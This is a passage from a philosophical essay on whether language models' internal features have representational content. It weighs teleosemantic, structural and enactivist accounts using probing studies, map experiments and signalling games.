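Code tests and proof checkers therefore avoid the problem with the 50 mistaken judgments, but they test a narrow range of things, which doesn't include the weather. A feature that helped a model pass code tests might acquire the function of tracking whether a list is sorted or a variable is empty, which are facts about what a computer does. A proof checker compares lines of symbols with rules, so it is debatable whether it tests anything outside text, but its verdict doesn't depend on what anyone believes. Reynolds likewise expects each new source of correction to improve performance only on the tasks that need it. Preference feedback, for instance, should make a model's conversation more fitting before it makes what the model says more answerable to the facts.

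The timing of the check also matters. Many current systems run their own code during use, read the error message and try again, so the system as a whole can correct its errors as it runs. But if the model's weights stay fixed, the error message doesn't help explain why any direction inside the model exists, so on a selected-effects theory the direction gains no function from it. Coelho Mollo and Millière ask what carries content in such a system, which could be the model, a planning component or the whole loop of model and tools.

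Rewarding a model for what a robot does is closer to the frog's situation, but giving the model a body alone adds nothing. In SayCan, a system from 2022, a language model broke spoken instructions into steps and a separate controller carried them out. Nobody retrained the language model on the robot's successes and failures, so according to Coelho Mollo and Millière its states represented the same things as before. They say something similar about CLIP, a network that learned to match pictures with captions. It succeeded whenever it found the right pairs, whatever else was true of the world.

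Coelho Mollo and Millière are more hopeful about vision-language-action models, in which one network learns to turn camera images and instructions into movements. Early examples were RT-2 and OpenVLA, and more recent ones include Google's Gemini Robotics and Physical Intelligence's π series. Developers train these models on recorded movements along with images, text and readings of the robot's position. Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that training preserves some of the resulting states because they help the robot choose actions that "make the world come out a certain way".

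How far this is true depends on the training signal. If the loss measures how closely the robot's movement matches a recorded demonstration, then copying a demonstrator's mistake counts as success, and the recordings play the same role as the judges' preferences. The world still affects training, because people mostly recorded movements that worked. If instead the robot tries to lift a cup and earns a reward only when the cup rises, the case is much more like the frog and the fly, because a state that normally occurs when the cup is on the left helps only if the cup really is on the left.

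A model could get a similar function for rain. Suppose it reads measurements of pressure and humidity, forecasts whether it will rain tomorrow, and earns a reward when the forecast matches a rain gauge. A critic could say that any resulting feature is only *for* predicting the gauge, which a garden sprinkler can also fill. The developers could then check the forecasts against hundreds of gauges, along with radar and cameras. Only rain is likely to make all these instruments indicate rain together. If a feature persisted because it helped to predict that agreement, we would have good reason to say that its function concerns rain. An ordinary chatbot's rain direction has no such history, so its function is at best divided between the weather and what people say and accept about it.

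### Directedness again

This would decide between the candidates for what a feature is about, but it wouldn't satisfy Hutto and Myin. The frog already has everything that the forecasting model gains from its gauges, and they still deny that its signal is true or false. If they agreed that training is a suitable kind of selection, they could say that the forecasting feature has Ur-intentionality, meaning that it is directed at rain as the frog is at flies, and that a high score before a dry day is a failure but not a false forecast. Cojocariu also considers animals' connection to the world real and free of content, so content in this sense isn't what he finds missing in language models.

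*The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis* (2026) argues that teleosemantics is limited because it explains what content a state has within a system that already puts its states to organised use, and takes that organisation for granted. A trained network has this kind of organisation, but so do the pancreas and the muscles that respond to insulin, and enactivists hold that the states of these organs are neither true nor false.

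If Hutto and Myin are right that content depends on shared practices of making claims, better sensors won't provide it. *Asymmetric Communication* (2026) applies a similar idea from Brandom to proposals for giving AI systems detailed internal models of the physical world. It calls such a model "a representation without a practice" and argues that enriching it brings a system no closer to meaning, because representation depends on people giving and assessing reasons.

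If content requires a standard of truth, as Hutto and Myin think, the training signals rank in the opposite order. Training against a rain gauge ties a feature firmly to the weather but involves no practice of making claims. Training on the verdicts of judges who compare answers for accuracy ties it to the weather only loosely, but the judges apply a standard of truth. It is doubtful that applying this standard to a model is enough to give its features content. A dog can learn to bark only at people its owner considers strangers without taking part in the owner's use of the word "stranger". Hutto and Myin could likewise ask whether the model itself treats an answer as something it might have to defend or take back, and its training history doesn't settle that.

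## Could matching structure supply content where correlation does not?

A probe for rain is used to find one score that correlates with one property. A map of France instead represents Lyon, Paris and Marseille with dots that have the same arrangement as the cities, though no dot looks like Lyon. Some philosophers think that internal states can represent things in a similar way, because the relations among the states match the relations among the things. They call this match a structural correspondence.

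### Four cities

Suppose four cities, A, B, C and D, lie at the corners of a rectangle 300 km wide and 400 km high. A model produces the vector (2, 1) when it reads the name of A, (5, 1) for B, (5, 5) for C and (2, 5) for D.

| Pairs | Distance between cities | Distance between vectors |
|---|---|---|
| A and B, C and D | 300 km | 3 |
| B and C, A and D | 400 km | 4 |
| A and C, B and D | 500 km | 5 |

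The vectors correspond structurally to the cities, because they can be paired in a way that preserves the pattern of distances. Suppose the model instead produces A's vector for B and B's for A. Each city's name still reliably produces a vector of its own, so the covariation is as good as before. But four of the six distances are now wrong. For example, A and C are 500 km apart, but their vectors are only 4 apart.

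A structural correspondence also allows inferences that separate correlations don't. Someone who knew the original vectors and the scale could work out the distance from A to C even if no text mentioned the two cities together. Engineers similarly test a model aircraft in a wind tunnel to learn about a real one.

Miłkowski calls this kind of information a "blind spot" in Hutto and Myin's analysis, since they consider only covariation. He traces the idea to the psychologist Kenneth Craik, who proposed in 1943 that thought works by modelling reality. Miłkowski adds that similarity, unlike covariation, can be one-way, because people judge North Korea to be more like China than China is like North Korea. But that is a fact about people's judgments, and the match in the table holds equally in both directions, so it doesn't make the vectors about the cities rather than the reverse.

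### Newman's objection

Matching structure is also very easy to find. The mathematician Newman (1928) made this objection in *Mr. Russell's "Causal Theory of Perception"*, responding to Bertrand Russell's claim that we can know only the structure of the world beyond our experience. To show how two things can share a structure, Newman uses a group of people, some of whom know each other. If you draw a dot for each person and join the dots of people who know each other, the drawing has the same structure as the group, although a line on paper is nothing like knowing someone. He points out that any collection of things can have a given structure, "provided there are the right number of them".

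To see why, we can label four mugs A, B, C and D, and say that two mugs are "5 apart" if the cities with the same letters are 500 km apart, and so on for the other distances. The mugs now match the cities perfectly, wherever we put them on the shelf, because we copied the relation from the cities. Newman concludes that a claim about structure is important only if we have specified the relation it concerns.

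Straight-line distance is an obvious relation to choose for the vectors. Once we choose it, the match could fail, because only 4 of the 24 ways to pair four vectors with four cities preserve all the distances. But swapping A with B and C with D gives a mirror image in which every distance is still right, so the structure doesn't determine whether (2, 1) goes with A or B. We know it goes with A only because the model produces (2, 1) when it reads A's name, which is covariation again.

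Miłkowski agrees that we have to specify the items before asking whether they match. He suggests doing so by looking at which properties affect the system that uses the information. The colours of the mugs or of a computer's wires could match almost anything, but they make no difference to what the computer does.

### Maps in language models

Gurnee and Tegmark (2023), in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, looked for a map of the world inside Llama-2, a family of language models. They gave the models the names of 39,585 places and trained linear probes to predict each place's latitude and longitude from the activations. On places the probes hadn't seen, the largest model's probe accounted for about 91% of the variation in the coordinates (*R*² = 0.911). For places within New York City, *R*² was only 0.359.

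Newman's objection has a practical counterpart here, because fitting a probe selects which relation among the activations to use. Gurnee and Tegmark noted that a model might have a separate feature for each country and no arrangement of countries. A probe could still get roughly the right latitudes by multiplying each feature by its country's latitude (47 for France, 27 for Egypt) and adding up the results, but the map would then come from the probe.

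Gurnee and Tegmark tested whether the model has its own spatial arrangement by leaving out one country at a time when training the probe. For each place, they measured error as the share of other places whose predicted positions were closer to its true location than its own predicted position was. The error rose from 0.071 to 0.164 for the left-out countries, still below the 0.5 expected by chance. The probe tended to put these countries in the right direction but not in the right spot. Gurnee and Tegmark call this weak evidence that the model has its own spatial arrangement, and they accept that a hierarchy of regional features might also explain it.

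*More than Correlation* (Chen, Gan and colleagues, 2023) compared distances directly, without a probe, in two smaller models, DeBERTa-v2 and GPT-Neo. For each country, the study ranked the other countries by distance on the globe and by distance between activations, then measured how well the two rankings agreed. The average agreement was about 0.21 on a scale from −1 to 1. Ignoring ties, this means about 60% of comparisons came out in the right order, when chance would give 50%. Yet linear probes on the same models could place cities roughly correctly on a world map. So how good the match is depends heavily on whether we measure distance in the whole activation space or only along directions a probe has picked out.

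It is harder to choose which distance counts when a representation is curved. *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (2026) reports that language models represent geographic maps as curved sheets, and *Probing for Representation Manifolds in Superposition* (2026) fits curves and surfaces for time and space to the activations of Llama 2-7b. Two points on a folded sheet of paper can be close together in a straight line but far apart along the paper. We have to choose one of these distances before we can say that the sheet matches the world, and the model's later layers might respond to either distance or to neither.

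The map could also get its content by matching the statistics of text instead of the globe. *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* reports that how often two place names occur together depends mainly on how far apart the places are. The paper proves that this is enough to produce map-like geometry in simple word vectors, and finds that the predictions carry over to larger models. Text therefore has much the same structure as the globe, and a model that matches one will tend to match the other.

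To test how much word statistics alone could recover, Barenholtz (2026), in *World Properties without World Models*, repeated the world-map analysis with fixed word vectors, which depend only on which words appear near each other. These gave an *R*² of 0.50 to 0.59. Llama-2 reached 0.88 to 0.91, mostly because it was better at putting places in the right country. Both methods ordered places poorly within countries. Fixed vectors for whole Wikipedia entries, which distinguish places that share a name, did as well as Pythia-2.8B, a small language model. These results do not rule out an internal map, and Barenholtz sets aside evidence from interventions. But they do show that successful decoding is weak evidence for a match with the world in particular.

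Sometimes there is nothing in the world for the structure of a set of vectors to match. Dragons don't exist, but *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) observes that the vector for "dragon" in English is close to those for "serpent" and "monster", and that the Portuguese word has the corresponding neighbours. The two sets of vectors therefore share a structure.

### When does a match explain success?

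Williams argues that a structural correspondence by itself can't give a language model's states content, because such correspondences are too common. He thinks it could if the model exploits it. This requires that the model's processing be sensitive to the internal relation, and that the match with the outside structure help explain why the model succeeds at its task.

Distances between a frog's neural states might by chance match distances between asteroids in another galaxy. Even if the frog's brain responds to those neural distances, the asteroids don't explain how the frog catches flies. It is hard to find any task where the world explains a language model's success, since both its inputs and its outputs are words. Williams recalls a thought experiment by the linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller, which resembles Harnad's Chinese dictionary. A clever octopus taps a telegraph cable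 between two islands and learns to impersonate one of the islanders, but it has never encountered the things they write about, such as coconuts.

Williams replies that a text-only task can still have standards that involve the world. Suppose Poland moves its capital from Warsaw to Kraków, but the news hardly spreads, and a model continues to answer "Warsaw". The model now fails if its task is to name the capital, but it still succeeds if its task is to produce the most probable next word. Williams decides which task the model has by looking at how it was trained. He thinks pre-training gives it only the task of producing probable text. Like Coelho Mollo and Millière, he concludes that human feedback can give it the task of answering truthfully. But judges who hadn't heard the news would still reward "Warsaw".

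Williams thinks that even a model with only pre-training might exploit a match with the world. To continue a text by someone who is bad at geography, the model could start from an accurate arrangement of countries and capitals and then adjust its answer away from the truth, or it could rely only on which names occur together. To find out which it does, Williams proposes changing the model's activations to match either the real pattern or the textual one more closely, and comparing how much each change improves its predictions. This test works only if the two patterns differ. Williams expects that they do, for example because "Australia" probably appears with "Sydney" more often than with its capital, Canberra.

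This is a good test of whether the structure matches the world or just simple word counts. But as with the weather and descriptions of it, a sceptic could say that an accurate map helps only because some more complicated pattern in the text matches the map.

### Moving cities

Williams regards the interventions by Chen and colleagues as a step towards such a test. They gave GPT-Neo sentences that named a city and ended "is located in the country of", and changed the activations at the city's name. Changing them so that the probe's estimate moved closer to the city's true coordinates raised accuracy by only 0.0018. Moving the estimate further away reduced accuracy almost to zero. Chen and colleagues suggest that the gain was small because the model was already doing about as well as it could. The drop may have occurred because 80 steps in the wrong direction left the activations so unlike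 normal ones that the model would have failed at any task.

In another experiment, they trained a classifier to name a city's country from the model's final activations. When they moved the model's representation of Tokyo towards that of Buenos Aires, the classifier's scores for Argentina and Brazil rose and its scores for Japan and China fell, though not by enough to change its answer. Random changes had no such effect on accuracy, so the direction of the move mattered.

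Williams has two reservations. The researchers counted true answers as successes, although the models' only task in pre-training was to produce probable ones. The researchers also didn't compare the real map with a textual alternative.

These experiments also move one city at a time and never require the model to compare two. The model could therefore pass even if each region of activation space only correlated with a country, as one score correlates with rain. The philosophers Miguel Segundo-Ortin and Daniel Hutto quote a similar doubt from Shea about the place cells in a rat's brain, which may guide the rat because each cell correlates with a location, regardless of how the cells relate to each other. A better experiment would ask the model which of two cities is closer to a third, and change only the distances between their vectors.

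Williams's best example of sensitivity to a relation concerns capitals. Jack Merullo and two colleagues found that a model answered "Warsaw" after they added a certain vector to its activations for Poland. When they added the same vector for China, the model tended towards "Beijing". The intervention had no effect in 37% of cases, but where it worked, the model seemed to rely on an offset that is much the same for every country and its capital. Williams speculates that the model calculates this offset from an example in the prompt, such as France and Paris. If so, the model uses structure, but the structure that explains its success could be either political or textual.

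### Similarity without accuracy

Suppose researchers settled all this and found a model that succeeds because distances between its vectors match distances between cities. Defenders of structural representation would then argue that because the vectors can match the cities more or less accurately, they have accuracy conditions and therefore content.

Segundo-Ortin and Hutto, in *Similarity-Based Cognition*, accept that similarity can guide behaviour but reject this argument. People can work out the moon's position from the level of the tide, but only their conclusions can be false, as with the forester and the tree rings. Inferring "more or less accurate" from "more or less similar" does seem mistaken. Two houses built from the same plans match closely. If one owner knocks down a wall, they match less well, but neither house becomes an inaccurate picture of the other.

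The philosopher Jonny Lee responds that some systems detect and correct mismatches, which looks like detecting an error. Segundo-Ortin and Hutto answer with the example of a machine that has a set of keys, one of which fits a lock. When a key won't turn, the machine tries the next. It responds to a mismatch of shape and eventually succeeds, but it contains no description of the lock.

Segundo-Ortin and Hutto also question whether brains use matching structure as people use maps. When a rat pauses before a journey, its place cells can fire in a sequence that corresponds to the route it is about to take. Miłkowski and Paweł Gładziejewski see this as something like consulting a map. Segundo-Ortin and Hutto reply that route planning would require another part of the brain to evaluate the possible routes, and that neuroscientists haven't yet shown where or how this happens. They allow that if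 brains did use these structures as maps, there would be strong reasons to call them representations. The issue is therefore partly empirical, and it may be easier to settle in a neural network, where researchers can record and change every step between the vectors and the answer.

### What structure adds to use and history

Suppose that a model uses the vectors for the four cities, and that training selected their arrangement because it preserved the distances between the cities. If the vectors for A and C are 4.5 apart, the model has the distance wrong by 50 km. A rain score has no comparably exact standard. If training selected the arrangement as a whole, the standard also applies to pairs that never mattered in training, so the vectors for B and D could be wrong about the distance between those cities even if no training text compared them. With 100 countries there are 4,950 distances,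 so a fairly short training history could supply many accuracy conditions.

Matching structure therefore helps specify what the content would be, which theories based on single correlations often struggle to do. It doesn't explain why a distance of 4.5 is an error and not just a looser fit. To explain that, the defender still has to appeal to function, and enactivists will raise the same objection about the vectors as they do about the frog's signal. Structure also gives little help in deciding whether the vectors represent the world or text, because text about places shares so much of the world's structure.

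Segundo-Ortin and Hutto say that adding teleosemantics to similarity doesn't help, relying on Hutto and Myin's argument from descriptions. Maps give another reason to doubt that argument, because a street map without labels can misplace a bridge without describing it *as* a bridge. Enactivists could answer that the printed map is inaccurate only because people have practices of making, reading and correcting maps.

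## Does the argument also take content away from human language?

That answer about maps works only if people's practices can give something a standard of accuracy. Hutto and Myin think they can, and that people who share a language have thoughts that can be true or false, which arose naturally. So they have to explain how creatures whose states had no content came to make claims, and why the hard problem doesn't defeat that explanation as well.

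### How a practice might create content

The explanation looks circular at first, because people have to learn a practice before they can join in, and learning seems to require thought. Satne, in *A Two-Step Theory of the Evolution of Human Thinking*, sets out the problem in four premises:

1. Thinking with content develops through cooperation and shared practices.
2. Taking part in those practices requires intelligence.
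3. Intelligence requires intentionality, which is being directed at things.
4. Intentionality requires content.

If all four premises are true, nobody could have joined the first practice without already having the content that the practice was supposed to explain. *The Natural Origins of Content* (Hutto and Satne, 2015) rejects the fourth. Creatures with only Ur-intentionality can still respond to and learn from each other, so a practice can begin before anyone has thoughts with content.

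Kiverstein and Rietveld (2015), in *The Primacy of Skilled Intentionality*, summarise how this might work. Evolution and learning leave an animal "set up to be set off" by certain things around it. In a social species, other individuals can do some of the setting up. Satne suggests three traits that would make this possible: a tendency to conform, a capacity to follow what others do, and an emotional sensitivity to their approval and disapproval. On her account, a frown can affect a child even if the child doesn't represent a rule or anyone else's opinion. Satne thinks the psychologist Michael Tomasello goes wrong here. He explains early human cooperation partly by each partner's knowledge of the other's goals, which seems to assume content from the start.

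Conformity is the first stage. The second involves public symbols and what Hutto and Myin call claim-making practices, in which people represent things "as being thus and so independently of what might be said about them". Suppose a small girl says "rain" when a garden sprinkler wets the window. Her father shakes his head, and after this happens a few times she stops saying it. So far she may only have picked up a habit that pleases her father. A year later her brother says it's raining. She shows him the sprinkler through the window, and he withdraws his claim. By then the word belongs to a practice of checking, challenging and withdrawing claims.

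On this view, content belongs to what people do with symbols, not to anything in their heads. In *Is radically enactive imagination really contentless?*, Facchin retells Hutto and Myin's example of someone who imagines a big silver arch. She gets it wrong if she is judging what the Arc de Triomphe looks like, but the same image serves her well if she is judging what it would look like in silver. Hutto and Myin conclude that the standard of correctness comes from the judgment and that the image alone has none. Facchin argues instead that the image is itself a vehicle of content.

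### Agreement is not truth

Approval and disapproval create a standard, but it may be the wrong one. In a village where everyone says a poisoned well is safe and scolds anyone who doubts it, a villager who calls the well safe conforms perfectly but says something false. Satne makes a related point against Tomasello, that speaking for a whole group does not by itself give someone a point of view independent of every group. Her point also counts against any account that appeals only to conformity, including her own sketch.

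The example of the girl at the window suggests that truth could enter when a community is willing to give up an agreed claim after a test goes against it, as when villagers test the water and a goat dies. This resembles Haugeland's idea that real representation needs a willingness to check one test against another. But the enactivist now has to describe the checking without assuming that the villagers already understand the claim they are checking. If the enactivist describes only sounds, frowns and changes of habit, it is hard to see why the result is more than a complicated habit. But saying that the villagers treat the dead goat as *evidence against the claim* assumes the content that the enactivist is trying to explain.

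Critics say that Hutto and Myin have not filled this gap. Thompson says they offer a proposal for an account, with few details from research on how children learn or how cultures pass on symbols. Heras-Escribano (2025), in *Radical Enactivism and the Neo-Pragmatist Problem of the Origins of Content*, objects that the move from directedness to content is "simply assumed, not explained", although he too wants an account without representations in basic minds.

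### The charge of a double standard

Miłkowski goes further and argues that Hutto and Myin cannot consistently make an exception for language. In 1933 the logician Alfred Tarski defined truth for formal languages, but he stressed that his definition doesn't work for natural languages such as English. Nobody has since produced a complete definition for natural languages that meets his standards. We can still state truth conditions for simple English sentences, as in "'Snow is white' is true if and only if snow is white". According to Miłkowski, theories of mental representation are likewise incomplete but can supply accuracy conditions for simple cases. He cites Burge's view that scientific models of early vision already do so.

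Miłkowski concludes that Hutto and Myin can consistently either accept content in both brains and language or deny it in both. Denying it in both is semantic nihilism, the view that nothing is ever true or false. This view is self-defeating, because asserting it means claiming that it is true. He therefore argues that, to be consistent, they should go back to accepting representation.

Hutto and Myin consider the general form of this objection, that the hard problem is a "universal acid" that would dissolve every theory of content, including theirs. They reply that the hard problem defeats only theories with narrower resources than their own. They justify drawing on anthropology and developmental psychology by defending what they call relaxed naturalism, the view that philosophy and the sciences constrain each other but neither has to reduce to the other.

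The first half of the reply is sound. A brain state that covaries with rain lacks something that a spoken claim about rain might get from the practice around it. Similarly, a coin works as money because of how people treat it, and chemical analysis wouldn't reveal its value. Miłkowski's own argument also points to a difference between the two cases. Denying that any statement is true is self-defeating, which is a good reason to be sure that language has content before anyone has explained how. Denying that a frog's signal is true isn't self-defeating, so this gives no reason to be sure that the signal has content.

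The second half is weaker. Anthropologists and developmental psychologists describe people as teaching, agreeing and correcting mistakes, and these descriptions usually take content for granted. If a relaxed naturalist may borrow them, it is unclear why a neuroscientist may not borrow talk of accuracy from vision science. Yet Hutto and Myin reject appeals to established scientific practice when their opponents use them to defend neural representations. The charge of a double standard seems fair here. They can answer it only by describing these practices without assuming content, which their critics say they haven't done.

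In *Being Clear on Content*, Coelho Mollo (2015) allows for a position between these two. He argues that cognitive science relies on a kind of content that need not be involved in beliefs or desires, and that Hutto and Satne leave no place for it. If he is right, an account of how people came to make claims could fully succeed without showing that everything simpler lacks content.

*From Deed to Word (2019)*, which is sympathetic to enactivism, objects to drawing a sharp line between minds with content and minds without it. Hutto and Myin accept that human minds evolved without any biological gap, but they hold that minds with content differ in kind from others, and they call this difference a "kink". The paper replies that using symbols is just a further extension of action, and that some animals already deceive. Smaller male fall field crickets, for example, produce courtship calls that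 signal the body size of males in better condition. The paper concludes that animals can represent things falsely. An enactivist would say that such a call works because females respond to a sound that usually goes with large males, which explains the deception without making the call a false claim. But a human liar succeeds in roughly the same way, so the enactivist still has to explain how the two cases differ.

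### Bootstrap hell

The same question about starting points arises for predictive processing, a popular theory that the brain constantly tries to anticipate its sensory input. The philosopher Andy Clark describes brains as "pro-active prediction engines" in *Conservative versus Radical Predictive Processing*. Facchin explains that the brain generates the signals it expects using a generative model, a body of acquired knowledge about how the surroundings produce sensory signals. It then compares the expected signals with those that arrive, and the mismatch, called prediction error, leads it to generate better expectations.

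Many defenders of the theory say that the generative model represents the hidden causes of the signals. If you hear barking behind a fence, your brain guesses that there is a dog. Hutto and Myin ask where the first such guess came from. To test the hypothesis that a dog is making the noise, a brain must already have a hypothesis about dogs. It can't have got this from its signals, because they only covary with things in the world, and it has no other access to the dog. Clark thinks a learner can escape this problem by repeatedly trying to predict its next input, and calls this a kind of bootstrap heaven. To Hutto and Myin it is bootstrap hell, since the learner needs content to begin acquiring it. They keep the predictive machinery but replace contentful predictions with "contentless embodied expectations", as Thompson quotes them.

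Korbak (2019), in *Unsupervised learning and the natural origins of content*, answers that unsupervised learning, in which nobody labels the data, can produce representations with content. He uses neural language models as an illustration, drawing on research that includes ELMo and GPT-2. Meta AI's *Self-supervised learning* uses the term "self-supervised" rather than "unsupervised" for systems that predict hidden parts of their input, because the input gives them so much feedback.

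Language models show that prediction can begin without content. A model with random weights and a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens gives "umbrella" a probability of roughly 1 in 50,000, whatever text it gets. That probability isn't a hypothesis about umbrellas, but training can still calculate the loss and change the weights. Eventually the probability of "umbrella" depends on whether the passage describes rain. So it is wrong to object that a learner needs contentful guesses before it can learn from its errors.

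It doesn't follow that the learner ends up with content. Hutto and Myin can say that it began with poor expectations and now has good ones, and that neither the old expectations nor the new ones were ever true or false. Language models are also an awkward example for Korbak's purpose, because they learn from text that people wrote. Even if a model's states had content, the enactivist could trace it to the human practice of making claims, which is reflected throughout the training data. A better test would use learners with no access to language.

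### Two monkeys and two calls

Signalling games provide such a test. The philosopher David Lewis introduced them in 1969 to explain how words could get their meanings by convention, but his players already had beliefs about each other. Brian Skyrms later showed that evolution or very simple learning could produce the same conventions. Korbak uses Skyrms's work as his other illustration.

Vervet monkeys bark at leopards and cough at eagles, so imagine a game between two monkeys. The sender sees which predator is coming and either barks or coughs. The receiver sees nothing, hears the call, and either climbs a tree or hides in a bush. Climbing is the right response to a leopard and hiding is the right response to an eagle. Each predator comes half the time, and both monkeys gain if the receiver responds correctly. The sender has four possible rules and so does the receiver, which makes 16 combinations:

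| Sender | Receiver | Combinations | Correct responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Barks at leopards, coughs at eagles | Climbs at a bark, hides at a cough | 1 | 100% |
| Coughs at leopards, barks at eagles | Hides at a bark, climbs at a cough | 1 | 100% |
| Gives a different call for each predator | Responds to each call in the wrong way | 2 | 0% |
| At least one of them always does the same thing | | 12 | 50% |

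Two combinations work perfectly, and nothing about barks or leopards favours one over the other, so the link between call and predator is as arbitrary as the link between the word "leopard" and the animal.

The monkeys can reach one of these combinations without understanding anything. For example, the sender could have a bag for each predator, containing one ball marked "bark" and one marked "cough". The receiver could have a bag for each call, containing one ball marked "climb" and one marked "hide". In each round, both draw a ball from the relevant bag, perform the action marked on it and put it back. If the response was right, each adds another ball of the kind just drawn to the same bag.

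Suppose a leopard comes first, the sender happens to bark, and the receiver happens to climb. The leopard bag now has two "bark" balls out of three, and the bark bag has two "climb" balls out of three. The chance of a correct response to the next leopard is (2/3 × 2/3) + (1/3 × 1/2), or about 61%. For an eagle, the chance drops to about 42%, because barking at an eagle is now more likely to make the receiver climb. The average is 51.4%, slightly above the initial 50%. Mathematicians have proved that, with two equally likely states, this process approaches one of the two perfect combinations with probability 1.

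At that point a bark removes the receiver's one bit of uncertainty about the predator. The game has also produced a standard that no observer chose, which smoke and tree rings lack. The monkeys bark at leopards *because* barking at leopards worked before, so a bark with no leopard fails by that standard. On Millikan's theory this is enough to make the bark false, since the sender and the receiver have adapted to each other as the beavers did.

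But the game leaves open whether a bark means "there is a leopard", which can be false, or "climb!", which can be a bad order but not a false one. Both readings predict the same calls, responses and rewards, so the game doesn't establish that the bark has a truth condition. A richer game might establish this. If a monkey on the ground climbed when it heard a bark, one already in a tree stayed put, and a mother fetched her infant, then "there is a leopard" would explain all three responses better than any single order. An enactivist could still describe the whole pattern as coordination that depends on where leopards are. The two-state game produces coordination with a standard of success, which counts as content only for someone who already accepts a theory like Millikan's.

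Networks can play such games too. *Interpretable agent communication from scratch with a generic visual processor* describes two networks that learned to communicate about objects in photographs, starting without shared symbols. The symbols they developed also worked for objects they hadn't seen in training, and stood for categories that people could partly interpret. These networks are a clearer case than a language model, since neither learned from human sentences. But they support the same conclusion as the monkey example, because their training rewarded successful coordination.

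### Does the social account need the same trick?

Korbak also charges that Hutto and Myin's own account relies on bootstrapping equivalent to the kind they criticise. This seems right about the account's structure. In it, the first human communities consisted of individuals without content, who adjusted to each other's responses until some of them were making claims. If many small adjustments can take a group from no content to content, then the fact that a brain or a network starts with none doesn't show that it will never have any. Hutto and Myin need to say what the group gains along the way that the solitary predictor doesn't.

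They can't say that it gains coordination. An earlier paper, *Scaffolded Minds And The Evolution Of Content In Signaling Pathways* (Korbak, 2015), argues that they have to explain language purely as a way of guiding joint action, and that simpler communication, such as signalling within and between cells, should then give rise to content as well. Adding approval and disapproval is not enough either. Suppose the monkey receiving an alarm call bites the sender whenever the alarm is false, and the sender becomes more careful. The bites enforce a standard, as human judges do when they rate a model's answers, but the receiver is not yet disagreeing with the sender.

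A more promising answer is that the group gains reasons. The girl at the window showed her brother something that counted against "rain", as well as punishing him for saying it, and he could have replied that the road was wet too. Sachs suggested to Hutto and Myin that enactivism would be better served by an account like Brandom's than by a cognitivist one. On Brandom's account, a claim's content depends on what it commits the speaker to and what would justify it. Such an account would separate claims from barks and explain why a misplaced assertion is an error, while a misplaced bark is a failure. It would also make their theory harder to complete, because they would have to explain how creatures without content came to treat one thing as a reason for another.

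On this social account, a neural network's claims would have content only if the network took part in giving and answering reasons for them. A feature inside the network would then help produce those claims without having content of its own.
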